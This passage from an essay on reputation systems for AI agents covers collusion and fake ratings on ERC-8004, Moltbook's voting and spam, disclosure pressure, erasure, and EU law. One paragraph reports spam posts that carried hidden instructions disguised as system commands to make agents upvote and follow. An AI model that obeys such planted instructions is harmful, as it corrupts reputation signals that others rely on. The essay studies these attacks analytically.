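The purchasing agent therefore needs two figures. It should choose a translator using ratings of the work itself, preferably from agents that have proved to be good judges of translation, and it can use the flow to decide how much to risk. Suppose the $45 and $120 translators each have a flow of $60 from the purchasing agent, and the ratings favour the more expensive one. A rule like AgentValve's would allow the $45 order and block the $120 order, steering the firm to the lower-rated translator. The purchasing agent could instead order half the manual from the $120 translator for $60. If the work is good, the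 purchasing agent's rating releases the $60 and adds an edge of another $60, so it can order the other half.

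## Collusion, slander and spam, and what running agent networks show

A purchasing agent that filters out every fake identity can still receive false ratings from real ones. The owners of the $30 and $45 translators could agree to praise each other's work, or to disparage the $120 translator that competes with both. Each owner may be a registered company with real customers and a domain it has held for years, so it would pass any test of whether it is a separate party.

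### False ratings from real agents

It is hard to tell whether the two translators praise each other because they are colluding or because they are satisfied customers. They might really buy from each other, for example when one has more orders than it can handle, and each would then have a receipt to attach to its rating. But they can also get receipts by each buying a $45 job from the other, losing only the transaction fees. Scores based on maximum flow limit the damage but don't prevent it. If honest agents extend $8 of trust to each translator, and the translators extend unlimited trust to each other, up to $16 can flow to either one, so each looks twice as trustworthy as it would based on its own customers' trust alone.

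Slander works better than praise when most ratings are high. Suppose a translator has 100 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and a gate requires an average of 90. If the translator's average is 85, it needs 50 more perfect ratings to reach 90. If its average is 95, six new ratings of 0 will push it below 90. In a market with few sellers, a dishonest translator may therefore gain more by attacking a rival than by inflating its own score.

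Retaliation discourages honest criticism. If the purchasing agent gives a translator 20 out of 100 and the translator gives it a 20 in return, other sellers may become reluctant to deal with it. A buyer that needs only one translation gains nothing by warning others, so even a small risk of revenge may keep it quiet. Under ERC-8004, a client can avoid this risk by rating from a wallet with no registered agent, which leaves the seller nothing to rate, but the same anonymity protects slanderers. Clients can also revoke a rating, although the revoked entry stays visible. Revocation lets a seller settle a dispute by refunding the client, but it also lets a client with no real complaint demand money to withdraw a bad rating.

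Ratings can become inflated even when nobody plans it. If half of all translators are good, good ones always get 100, and bad ones get 100 only 20% of the time, a rating of 100 raises the odds that a translator is good from 1:1 to 5:1. If bad translators instead get 100 in 90% of cases because buyers are polite or afraid of revenge, the odds rise only to 10:9. Xiong and colleagues found signs of inflation on BNB Smart Chain, one of the three blockchains in their study of ERC-8004. Of 159 agents with ratings both there and on Base, a second blockchain, nearly all averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, the same agents ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

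### Whether an enemy's enemy is a friend

A trust graph could give more weight to bad experiences by recording distrust as well as trust. EigenTrust discards distrust, but Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) tried to use it in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, with data from Epinions, a website that paid people for product reviews according to how often others read them. The payments attracted cheats, which is partly why, about six months after its launch, the site began letting users mark each other as distrusted.

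Two negative edges in a row are ambiguous, and Guha and colleagues describe two ways to read them. Suppose the purchasing agent distrusts the $30 translator, which distrusts the $120 translator. The $30 translator's values may be so opposed to the purchasing agent's that any agent it distrusts is probably fine. Multiplying the edges gives this result, since −1 × −1 = 1. Alternatively, the $30 translator may just have low standards, and an agent that fails even those must be worse still. Adding the edges gives this result, since −1 + −1 = −2.

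Either reading gives a known cheat influence over others. The cheat can help an accomplice by condemning it if designers multiply, or harm an honest competitor by condemning it if they add. Multiplication can also make an agent distrust itself. If A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A, the product around the circle is negative, so A distrusts A. Negative edges don't fit the random walk behind EigenTrust either, because a walker can't follow an edge with a negative probability. *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) also describes the difficulty of finding a logically consistent model.

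Guha and colleagues' most successful approach lets trust travel any number of steps but allows distrust only on the last step. In the earlier network, A gave 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C, and B gave 0.5 to D. If C distrusts D completely, A's first estimate of D is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.125. Without C's distrust, it would be 0.375. An agent that nobody trusts can't influence A's view of anyone by praising or condemning them.

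They tested this on 131,829 Epinions users with 841,372 ratings of each other, 85% of which expressed trust. They hid 3,250 ratings one at a time and tried to predict each from the rest. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong 15% of the time. The table shows how often the best combination of settings was wrong with each treatment of distrust. Its second column uses a sample with equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, where guessing would be wrong half the time:

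| Treatment of distrust | Errors on all hidden ratings | Errors on the balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Propagate trust only | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Allow distrust on the last step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Propagate distrust like trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

The table probably understates the value of recording distrust, because even the trust-only version used each user's own marks of distrust to turn a score into a verdict. Propagating distrust freely did far worse under some other settings, with 36.5% of predictions wrong when judgements passed only along direct chains and a simpler rule decided the verdict.

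However, the test measured only whether a method could predict whom a user would distrust, not whether the distrust was deserved. If slanderers had turned users against an honest reviewer, the test would have counted a correct prediction of their distrust as a success.

The one-step rule also doesn't stop slander by agents that others still trust. C's warning removes two thirds of D's score even if C is a competitor and the warning is false, but ignoring the warning would protect D if it really is a swindler. One compromise is to count a complaint only if it comes with proof of purchase. Complaints could still be false, but giving the $120 translator six false zeros would then require $720 of orders.

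### What the ratings on ERC-8004 contain

ERC-8004 has no such requirement. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They suspected most reviewers of belonging to coordinated groups:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
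| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspected reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspected reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file listing at least one service, and a listed service may not work. Many registrations came from templates. The same description of a trading agent appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

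Xiong and colleagues argue that an average rating can serve as a trust score only if four conditions hold. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest ratings must not be able to shift the average arbitrarily, each rating must reflect a real and verifiable interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns. They found that ERC-8004 met none of these conditions.

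The scales differ even among ratings with the same label. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. On Base, more than 700 entries recorded revenue, with values up to almost 5,000, so an average of all entries would mix dollar amounts with review scores.

A single rating can also outweigh any realistic number of honest ones, because the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. To move an average from *m* to a target *τ* when an agent has *n* ratings, an attacker submits

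(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to 0. A limit of 100 per rating would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that an attacker could shift their averages without extreme values. On each chain, one extra rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90.

ERC-8004 leaves readers to choose which clients' ratings to count and relies on other services to judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues say that this reviewer reputation layer doesn't exist yet. A purchasing agent could start with ratings from its own trading partners, but a newcomer would have little basis for choosing whose ratings to count.

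On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a deal, neither a claimed proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues searched Base for the type of transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made one.

Even a claimed payment proof is weak evidence, because the registry doesn't check it. On Base, suspected reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed payment proof and the same share of those without any evidence. A purchasing agent that prefers ratings with receipts therefore has to look up each receipt itself. The payment alone may still not show which seller the money was for, because 668 of the 669 ratings on Base with an x402 payment code led to one escrow account that many sellers share.

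Manipulating ratings costs little compared with even the small sums at stake. The median agent on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could identify had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Since $0.70 is hardly worth stealing, much of the fake reviewing on Base probably had another purpose, such as making a service look busy. Of the rated agents there, 11,800 had no registration file, so a buyer couldn't have learned from the registry what they offered or how to reach them. Nearly all of these agents had ratings from suspected reviewers.

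On Ethereum, the pattern looked more like an attempt to attract customers. Suspected reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that listed a service, a higher share than for any other kind of agent. When such an agent also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the suspected ratings lowered its score by a median of 15.9 points.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new blockchain wallet normally needs money for fees before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They suspected reviewers whose funding led back to the same origin, even if the trail crossed from one blockchain to another.

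This method could wrongly implicate strangers. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often get their first money from one of the exchange's own accounts, so two people who have never met can have the same funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary accounts. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees could create the same false link, as could a firm whose agents each review their own suppliers honestly.

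The exclusion also lets some coordinated reviewers through. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. After that, 79 of them never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues identified this group by tracing who had operated the contract, which their basic test doesn't do.

The behaviour of reviewers in the largest groups supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70. Twenty independent customers would be very unlikely to rate this way. The shares of suspected reviewers are less certain, because they depend on how many honest people share a funder.

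For agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had ratings from others, the suspected coordinated ratings lowered the score by a median of 9.1 points. This could be slander, but a script that gives nearly every agent a 70 would have the same effect.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the team behind the standard and recommended six changes, which they have not built or tested. Each would help with one weakness but leave a way around it:

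| Weakness | Recommended change | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders look like working agents | Define one test for a live agent and hide those that fail | A live agent may still do bad work |
| Ratings use different scales | Give each label a fixed unit and range | Reviewers may disagree about what deserves an 80 |
| One rating can move the average | Use a median or trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence | Most agents have few ratings |
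| Ratings need no deal behind them | Require a verifiable payment or task, or at least mark the ratings that have one | Colluders can pay each other |
| Ratings cost almost nothing | Require a deposit, or give more weight to reviewers who have spent more | Deposits need a judge, and small buyers lose influence |
| One party can use many wallets | Treat wallets with the same funder or verified owner as one reviewer | Attackers can fund each wallet separately |

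A better formula, such as the median, isn't enough to prevent manipulation. An attacker can control a median by supplying about half of all the ratings. Rated agents on Base had an average of only 4.3 ratings, so five false ones would typically be enough, at a total cost of about 1.4 cents. A cap on each reviewer is more useful, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, but a cap needs a reliable way to tell reviewers apart.

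Requiring a payment and counting wallets by owner would work better together than separately, because an attacker would then need both real purchases and several apparently unrelated owners. Zhang and colleagues cite the same measurements as a reason not to rely directly on ERC-8004's ratings, and AgentValve limits losses through flows instead.

### Few ratings between agents

Most of the ratings don't connect one registered agent to another, so they don't yet form the trust graph that the purchasing agent would search. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on the forum Ethereum Research, covers Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had no recorded clients, and only 35 had more than four. Ratings came mainly from ordinary wallets, and OB-David concluded that the system was not yet a mature trust network between agents.

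An ordinary wallet may belong to a person or to an agent that never registered, so the data can't show how many of the reviewers were human.

One reader replied that agents may be working together and judging each other off the blockchain, where the analysis can't detect it. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording anything. He pointed to the much larger number of ratings on Base. The reader's explanation is plausible because A2A's task records normally stay with the two parties, but the purchasing agent can't use a recommendation it can't see. The ratings on Base don't help much either, since Xiong and colleagues attributed more than 90% of them to suspected reviewers.

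### A social network with 88 agents per person

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, while humans are supposed only to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). The security company Wiz then discovered that the site had left its database open. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per account. A person could register any number of agents with a simple script, and the security hole let outsiders post as any agent.

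Li tried to find out how many agents were acting on their own. Many ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, so Li took regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly and the rest fell in between.

These figures are rough, because a person can run a spam script on a timer and an agent may post irregularly because it often has nothing to post. Li's main check relies on a 44-hour shutdown after which all agents had to log in again, but Li's explanations of what followed conflict. Li first says that irregular accounts returned early because the regular ones needed their owners to reconnect them, then says that regular accounts surged over the following days because they didn't need their owners to do this.

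For a trust graph, the number of independent owners matters more than the number of autonomous agents. If one person runs 88 agents, the agents' votes are one opinion, whether that person writes each post or the agents do.

### Votes, spam and karma on Moltbook

Votes on Moltbook went to very few accounts. Price and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. In the first 12 days it was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Early accounts collected far more upvotes than later ones, partly because they had more time. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed the site until 9 March and found a coefficient of 0.935 for karma, the running score an account earns from votes.

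Agents on Moltbook almost never downvoted anything. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes and only 1,084 received a downvote, so spam and scams could stay up without losing karma. The laboratory agents that gossiped about each other had a similar bias towards praise.

Spammers soon tried to obtain karma directly. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) traced 7,179 posts on 31 January to two accounts that one operator probably controlled. Most were copies of a post titled "Karma for Karma", which offered to trade votes, and 4,999 of these appeared within one minute. The other 1,884 posts contained hidden instructions to upvote and follow, disguised as system commands. This attack has no close equivalent among human voters, because a language-model agent that mistakes the text for a real instruction may vote without forming any opinion of the post.

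Moltbook added a test for new posts in early February, but 10a Labs notes that people could pass it by hand or with a language model. Li found that four other accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the study period, and that they posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their share of comments fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

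Researchers still disagree about whether karma measures trust. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and follower count in a sample of 3,050 posts. They call karma a "robust indicator" of trust between agents and argue that agents choose to follow those with a good record.

The correlation is too weak and too ambiguous to show this. Karma accounts for about 18% of the variation in followers. Both measure popularity, and both would be higher for accounts that joined early or often appeared at the top of the feed. Ting and colleagues didn't check whether agents with more karma gave better advice or kept their promises.

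Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that Moltbook's quality filters don't work. Their best evidence concerns the instruction files that agents regularly download from the site. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site made upvoting an explicit step in their checklist. Vote counts therefore depend partly on how Moltbook words a file, and whoever edits that file can change every agent's karma.

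Votes did carry some information about posts, though. Li found that posts on themes the site had suggested averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts, and that 17% of them were promotional, compared with 53% of the others. Agents may have preferred better posts or rewarded posts that matched their instructions. Either way, the votes would not help the purchasing agent much, because an agent can write popular posts and still translate badly.

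Ting and colleagues report that Meta has bought Moltbook, which has continued to grow under its new owner. By 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues had counted 1.3 million posts by about 121,000 agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), last revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. Posts have roughly tripled between the two counts, while the number of active agents has grown by about half, to about an eighth of the 1.5 million sign-ups reported in February.

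### Who can remove the false votes

Moltbook and ERC-8004 both make it easy to create identities and vote, so a few operators can produce a large share of the activity. Neither reliably connects a vote to work that somebody paid for or checked. But once false votes exist, outsiders are in a very different position on each.

ERC-8004 publishes the wallet behind every rating, so Xiong and colleagues could remove the reviewers they suspected and recalculate the scores. The purchasing agent could likewise calculate a score from only the reviewers it has reason to trust. Moltbook's public data contain vote totals but not the voters' names, as Price and colleagues note, so an outsider can't calculate a personalised score or subtract the votes that "Karma for Karma" may have generated.

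Moltbook has the advantage of an operator who can block accounts, as the sharp drop in comments after the flood suggests. ERC-8004 has no operator to remove false ratings, and a rating stays on the ledger even if its author revokes it. Each reader therefore has to filter the ratings, which takes effort and produces different results for different readers.

Epinions had an operator and a record of who trusted whom, and about 15% of its users' ratings of each other expressed distrust. On Moltbook, about one comment in 6,000 received a downvote. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Guha and colleagues' method would have very little data on distrust to use there, even if Moltbook published the voters' names.

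## Opting out of reputation, and what silence costs

Some owners will want accurate ratings removed as well as false ones. Take Claire, a freelancer in Lyon whose agent sells Korean translations. She could want any of four things:

- *Not to be listed.* Claire has enough regular clients and doesn't want strangers' agents to find hers.
- *Not to be scored.* She is happy for buyers to find the agent and read its reviews, but she doesn't want a single number to decide whether they hire it.
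- *To have a record erased.* The agent ran on a poor model two years ago, and its bad ratings from that time still count against it.
- *To keep settings apart.* The same agent books Claire's medical appointments, and she doesn't want her translation clients to learn about them.

A registry can stop listing Claire's agent, but her clients can still recommend it or warn others about it. If its ratings are public, nobody can promise her that it won't be scored. ERC-8004 publishes no official score for her to opt out of, because readers calculate their own. It also has no operator who could erase the agent's old ratings.

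People can keep settings apart without deleting anything, as long as nobody can connect the records. Claire could use one wallet for translations and another for medical appointments. But if she funds both from the same account, anyone can link them with the method Xiong and colleagues used to find coordinated reviewers. As a society gets better at catching Sybil identities, it becomes harder for honest people to keep parts of their lives separate.

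### Whose privacy is at stake

An agent's record is mostly a record of its principal's affairs. Suppose the Danish firm's purchasing agent pays a Korean translator, then a trademark lawyer in Seoul, then a freight agent that ships to Busan. A competitor that knows which wallet is the agent's could work out months in advance that the firm plans to enter the Korean market. It would also learn who translates for the firm, so the translator loses some privacy too.

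Individuals may have more to lose. Flanagan's examples of what people might ask an agent to do include finding affordable housing, navigating websites that a disability makes difficult, and working out whether they can afford to retire. Web browsing already exposes some of this, but an agent's dealings can also reveal what the person was trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Flanagan worries that the information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could identify its user.

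Buyers seldom need most of this information. *Privacy and Markets* argues that markets work better when traders don't know each other's politics or beliefs, because they then focus on price and quality. By that argument, a trust graph should record whether Claire's translations are accurate, but not who ordered them. This is hard because buyers need to know something about the raters to decide which ratings to believe.

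### How disclosure unravels

Even if Claire fully controlled her record, she might feel compelled to show it. Economists including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out why around 1980, and Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, applied their argument to personal data. The standard example is a seller with a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The seller may stay silent about the number but faces a stiff penalty for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because buyers would otherwise pay for fewer. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 discloses too, and so on down to the seller with one orange.

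The argument has four premises:

1. Disclosure is free.
2. Buyers can verify whatever a seller discloses.
3. Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
4. Buyers know that every seller has something to disclose.

Suppose that ten translation agents have qualities from 1 to 10, and that buyers pay each agent the quality they expect from it. They expect a silent agent to have the average quality of all silent agents. Agents then disclose in four rounds:

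| Round | Silent at the start | Their average quality | Agents that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Only agent 1 stays silent, and buyers now know exactly how good it is. If all ten agents had stayed silent, each would have earned 5.5. Agents 2 to 5 disclosed voluntarily, but only because better agents had done so first, and they now earn less than 5.5.

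Peppet questions whether such disclosure is really voluntary. One of his students learned that another job applicant was telling employers she didn't want children in the next five years. This pressured the other women to say something similar, in case employers misread their silence. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, used the same point to promote the system. He told a reporter that opting out puts "more of a flag on you than just being part of the system".

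### When agents can afford to stay silent

Disclosure is rarely free. Suppose it costs each of the ten agents 2. Agents 8 to 10 still disclose at once, because they keep at least 6, more than the 5.5 they would get if everyone stayed silent. The average of the silent agents falls to 4, so agent 7 discloses and keeps 5. The average falls again to 3.5, so agent 6 discloses and keeps 4. The remaining five average 3, which is exactly what agent 5 would keep by disclosing, so agents 1 to 5 stay silent. Only agents 8 to 10 end up with more than the 5.5 that every agent would have earned if nobody could disclose. Agents 6 and 7 end up with less, even though they paid to disclose.

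Peppet cites a study of used-car auctions on eBay, where sellers readily posted photographs because it cost them little, but disclosed less when the cost was higher. For a translation agent, the main obstacle is often confidentiality, since proving that it did a good job may reveal the client. Cryptographic proofs that hide the client would reduce this problem, but they would also make agents that stay silent look worse.

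The premise about verification is the weakest for agents today. If agent 3 can claim a quality of 10, buyers will ignore such claims and honest agents will gain nothing by disclosing. Sellers write their own A2A cards, and hardly any ratings on ERC-8004 come with evidence of a deal. An agent with no ratings there should therefore lose little with a careful buyer. If developers repair the registry so that buyers can believe the ratings, an agent without them will lose more.

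Buyers also don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. Before American law required nutrition labels on salad dressings, makers of low-fat dressings consistently used them and makers of fattier ones didn't. The study that Peppet describes attributes this to shoppers' difficulty judging how much fat an unlabelled dressing contained. It could be any amount above the fattiest labelled one, so shoppers couldn't tell very fatty dressings from moderately fatty ones. In another study, women and African-American applicants to US colleges were more likely to withhold reasonable test scores, perhaps because they shared a view that the test was unfair.

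Peppet expects insurers and other professional buyers to be less forgiving than shoppers. Purchasing agents could be even stricter, because an owner can program one to reject every agent without a record. Yu and Singh's test already rejects such agents whenever its threshold is above zero.

Some agents are silent because they have no record to show. Suppose ten newcomers join the example where disclosure is free, with the same spread of quality but no records. Agents 5 to 10 disclose and agents 1 to 4 stay silent. Buyers can't tell the silent agents from the newcomers, so they value them all at about 4.6. The newcomers are worth 5.5 on average, so the bad agents' silence lowers what buyers will offer them. The larger the share of newcomers, the safer it is for bad agents to hide among them. On Ethereum, most registered agents have no recorded clients, so buyers can infer hardly anything from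 an empty record.

### When erasure becomes whitewashing

Claire wants to erase ratings of a model she no longer uses, but a swindler could make the same request. Suppose an agent has 90 ratings of 95 and ten ratings of 0 from clients it cheated. Its average is 85.5, so it fails a gate set at 90. If it can choose which ratings to erase, it can delete the ten zeros and bring its average back to 95. If it has to erase all of them or none, it can erase them all and become a newcomer again under the same name.

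A cheat may prefer erasing its record to taking a new name, because erasure lets it keep its domain, wallet and regular clients. Erasure would also undermine a system that gives each principal only one identifier, since a cheat that can erase the record attached to its identifier doesn't need a second one. Honest newcomers would suffer much of the harm, as they do whenever cheats can easily start again.

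If a registry showed that an agent had erased its record, buyers would probably take this as a bad sign, and Claire would gain little from her request. If the registry hid the erasure, the swindler would gain as much as she did. To help Claire without helping the swindler, the registry would have to decide what can be erased based on what the ratings are about. It could let owners retire ratings of an old software version but keep proven thefts and leaks on the principal's record. Someone would then have to judge what counts as a theft and check that the old version is no longer in use.

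### What a deletion does to everyone else

Deleting one agent also changes other agents' scores. In the earlier network, A trusted B and C, B trusted C and D, and C trusted D. Suppose B leaves and takes all its edges with it. The table shows how C and D then look to A, first by personalised EigenTrust score with *a* at 0.2, then by maximum flow:

| | C's score | D's score | C's flow | D's flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
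| Before B leaves | 0.167 | 0.225 | 7 | 8 |
| After B leaves | 0.328 | 0.262 | 3 | 3 |

Both scores rise because fewer agents now share the same total, and C overtakes D even though neither has done anything. The loss of flow has a more direct effect. Under AgentValve, A could previously buy a $5 translation from D, but now the system would block the payment. If B is a busy freight agent that has introduced hundreds of traders to each other, its departure could cut many of them off.

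A system could reduce this effect by replacing the paths through B with direct edges. A would then give 0.625 of its trust to C and 0.375 to D, and D would still score higher than C, 0.318 to 0.227. But the graph would still contain B's opinions, now presented as A's. If B asked to leave because it didn't want anyone to use its opinions, this wouldn't meet its request.

Reputation systems built on payment graphs can also score people who never agreed to take part. Anduin reads x402 payments from public blockchains, so it can rate a translator that has never registered anywhere. It also treats the translator's customers as recommenders, though they may only have wanted a translation. None of them can withdraw, because nobody can delete the payments and anyone can copy them. An owner can move to a new wallet, but then has no payment history and looks like a newcomer.

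### Four policies for agents that opt out

Peppet compares three kinds of legal rule that could protect people who stay silent. A "don't ask" rule would forbid buyers to request a record, but agents with good records would volunteer them anyway. A "don't tell" rule would forbid agents to show their records. The United States applies one to bank examinations, because healthy banks would otherwise publish their results and customers would abandon the weaker ones. But few societies would forbid an honest translator to advertise its good work. Peppet therefore favours "don't use" rules, which forbid decision-makers to rely on certain information however they obtained it. In the United States, for example, creditors may not deny credit because of a bankruptcy more than ten years old.

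The same difficulties affect four policies that an agent society could adopt. The table applies them to the ten agents, assuming that disclosure is free and that buyers can verify the records:

| Policy | Result for the ten agents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Only agent 1 stays out | Buyers treat silence as a bad record |
| Opt-out with a neutral default of 5.5 | Agents 1 to 5 opt out | Buyers overpay for silent agents |
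| Expiry of old records | Buyers see only recent work by all ten | A cheat can wait until its record expires |
| Mandatory scoring for high stakes | All ten show records for large risks, and none has to for small ones | Somebody has to decide which risks are large |

Unravelling can leave agents with little choice in practice about joining an opt-in system, even though such a system seems the most respectful of choice. A neutral default protects silent agents only if buyers follow it. Agents 1 to 5 are worth 3 on average, so a buyer that values them at 5.5 loses 2.5 per purchase and has good reason to ignore the rule. It may also find a substitute for the forbidden information. Peppet describes American colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances but can favour those who apply early, who tend to need less aid. A purchasing agent could similarly favour translators with old domains.

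Expiry applies to everyone, so an agent without an old record doesn't look suspicious. Expiry also suits software, because ratings from two years ago may describe a different model. The main question is how long to keep evidence of fraud. In the earlier example, a translator that needed five periods to recover from a theft forfeited about $41, so stealing $50 was profitable. If the record of the theft lasts seven periods, the translator forfeits about $52, and stealing $50 is no longer profitable. Larger thefts would need longer records. The record deters theft only if the owner can't return sooner under a new name.

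If scoring were mandatory only for high-stakes jobs, Claire's agent could sell web-shop texts without any record, while a buyer with an unpublished manual could demand one. The stakes have to include more than the price, since a $45 translation job can expose a secret worth thousands. A cheat could also split a large job into many small ones, so buyers would have to add up their exposure to each principal. Even so, combining this policy with expiry seems better than a neutral default, because it requires buyers to ignore a record only when they have little to lose or the evidence is old.

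### The law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not software or companies. Claire can use it if a rating of her agent relates to her as an identifiable person, but the Danish firm can't use it to protect its own record. Article 17 lets her demand erasure in certain cases, such as when a registry no longer needs the data or when she withdraws the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims, so a registry might refuse to delete an honest review or the record of a fraud that a client is taking to court.

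Public blockchains make erasure even harder. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the EU's data-protection authorities advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's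 argument, possibly neither company would have had to explain how the score led to the refusal.

Under the ruling, a company that calculates a score for Claire's agent may be making a decision about Claire if most buyers automatically reject agents below a threshold. Losing one $45 order is probably not significant enough, but losing access to most of the market could be. The ruling is harder to apply to ERC-8004, where each buyer calculates its own score.

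On the same day, the court ruled that a private agency may not keep records of discharged debts longer than the public register does. Germany's register deleted these records after six months, while SCHUFA had kept them for three years. In February 2025, the court ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated credit score used their data. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract.

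The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which might have exempted some companies that score wallets without being able to identify their owners. Member states rejected that change in their negotiating position of October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also appeared to drop the proposed restructuring of Article 22 from their first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

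The Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) keeps the right in Article 22 but clarifies the exception for contracts. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. This might make it easier for a company to justify letting its agent choose contractors on its own. The draft would also let companies refuse access requests that they can show to be abusive, such as those a person offers to withdraw in return for a benefit.

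Access matters because people can't challenge a score they don't know about. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a European Trade Union Institute study describes the Commission's proposal as a threat to such rights. None of these changes is law yet. On 23 November 2026, Duball reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the final negotiations hadn't begun and that the Commission hoped the European Parliament would settle its position in early 2027.

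The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025, by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data arose, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. It doesn't cover scores for software as such, but a landlord's agent that rejected Claire because her translation agent had poor reviews could come close to the ban on unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting.

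Amendments to the AI Act that negotiators agreed on in May 2026 concern other matters. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists AI literacy, conformity assessment, test environments and the duties of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* announces a new ban on apps that create fake nude images.

### Social scoring that nobody designed

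A society of agents might develop social scoring without anybody setting out to build it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore this possibility in a scenario about welfare benefits, in which citizens' agents apply for benefits and government agents check the claims:

1. A government agent labels an applicant "high risk", partly because of a neutral-looking fact, such as a postcode, that happens to correlate with ethnicity or poverty.
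2. Agents at other offices receive the label without the evidence behind it and treat it as a fact about the person.
3. Those agents use similar data and methods, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation, which counts the same evidence more than once.
4. The applicant faces more checks and slower decisions. The checks uncover more irregularities, which seem to prove that the label was right.

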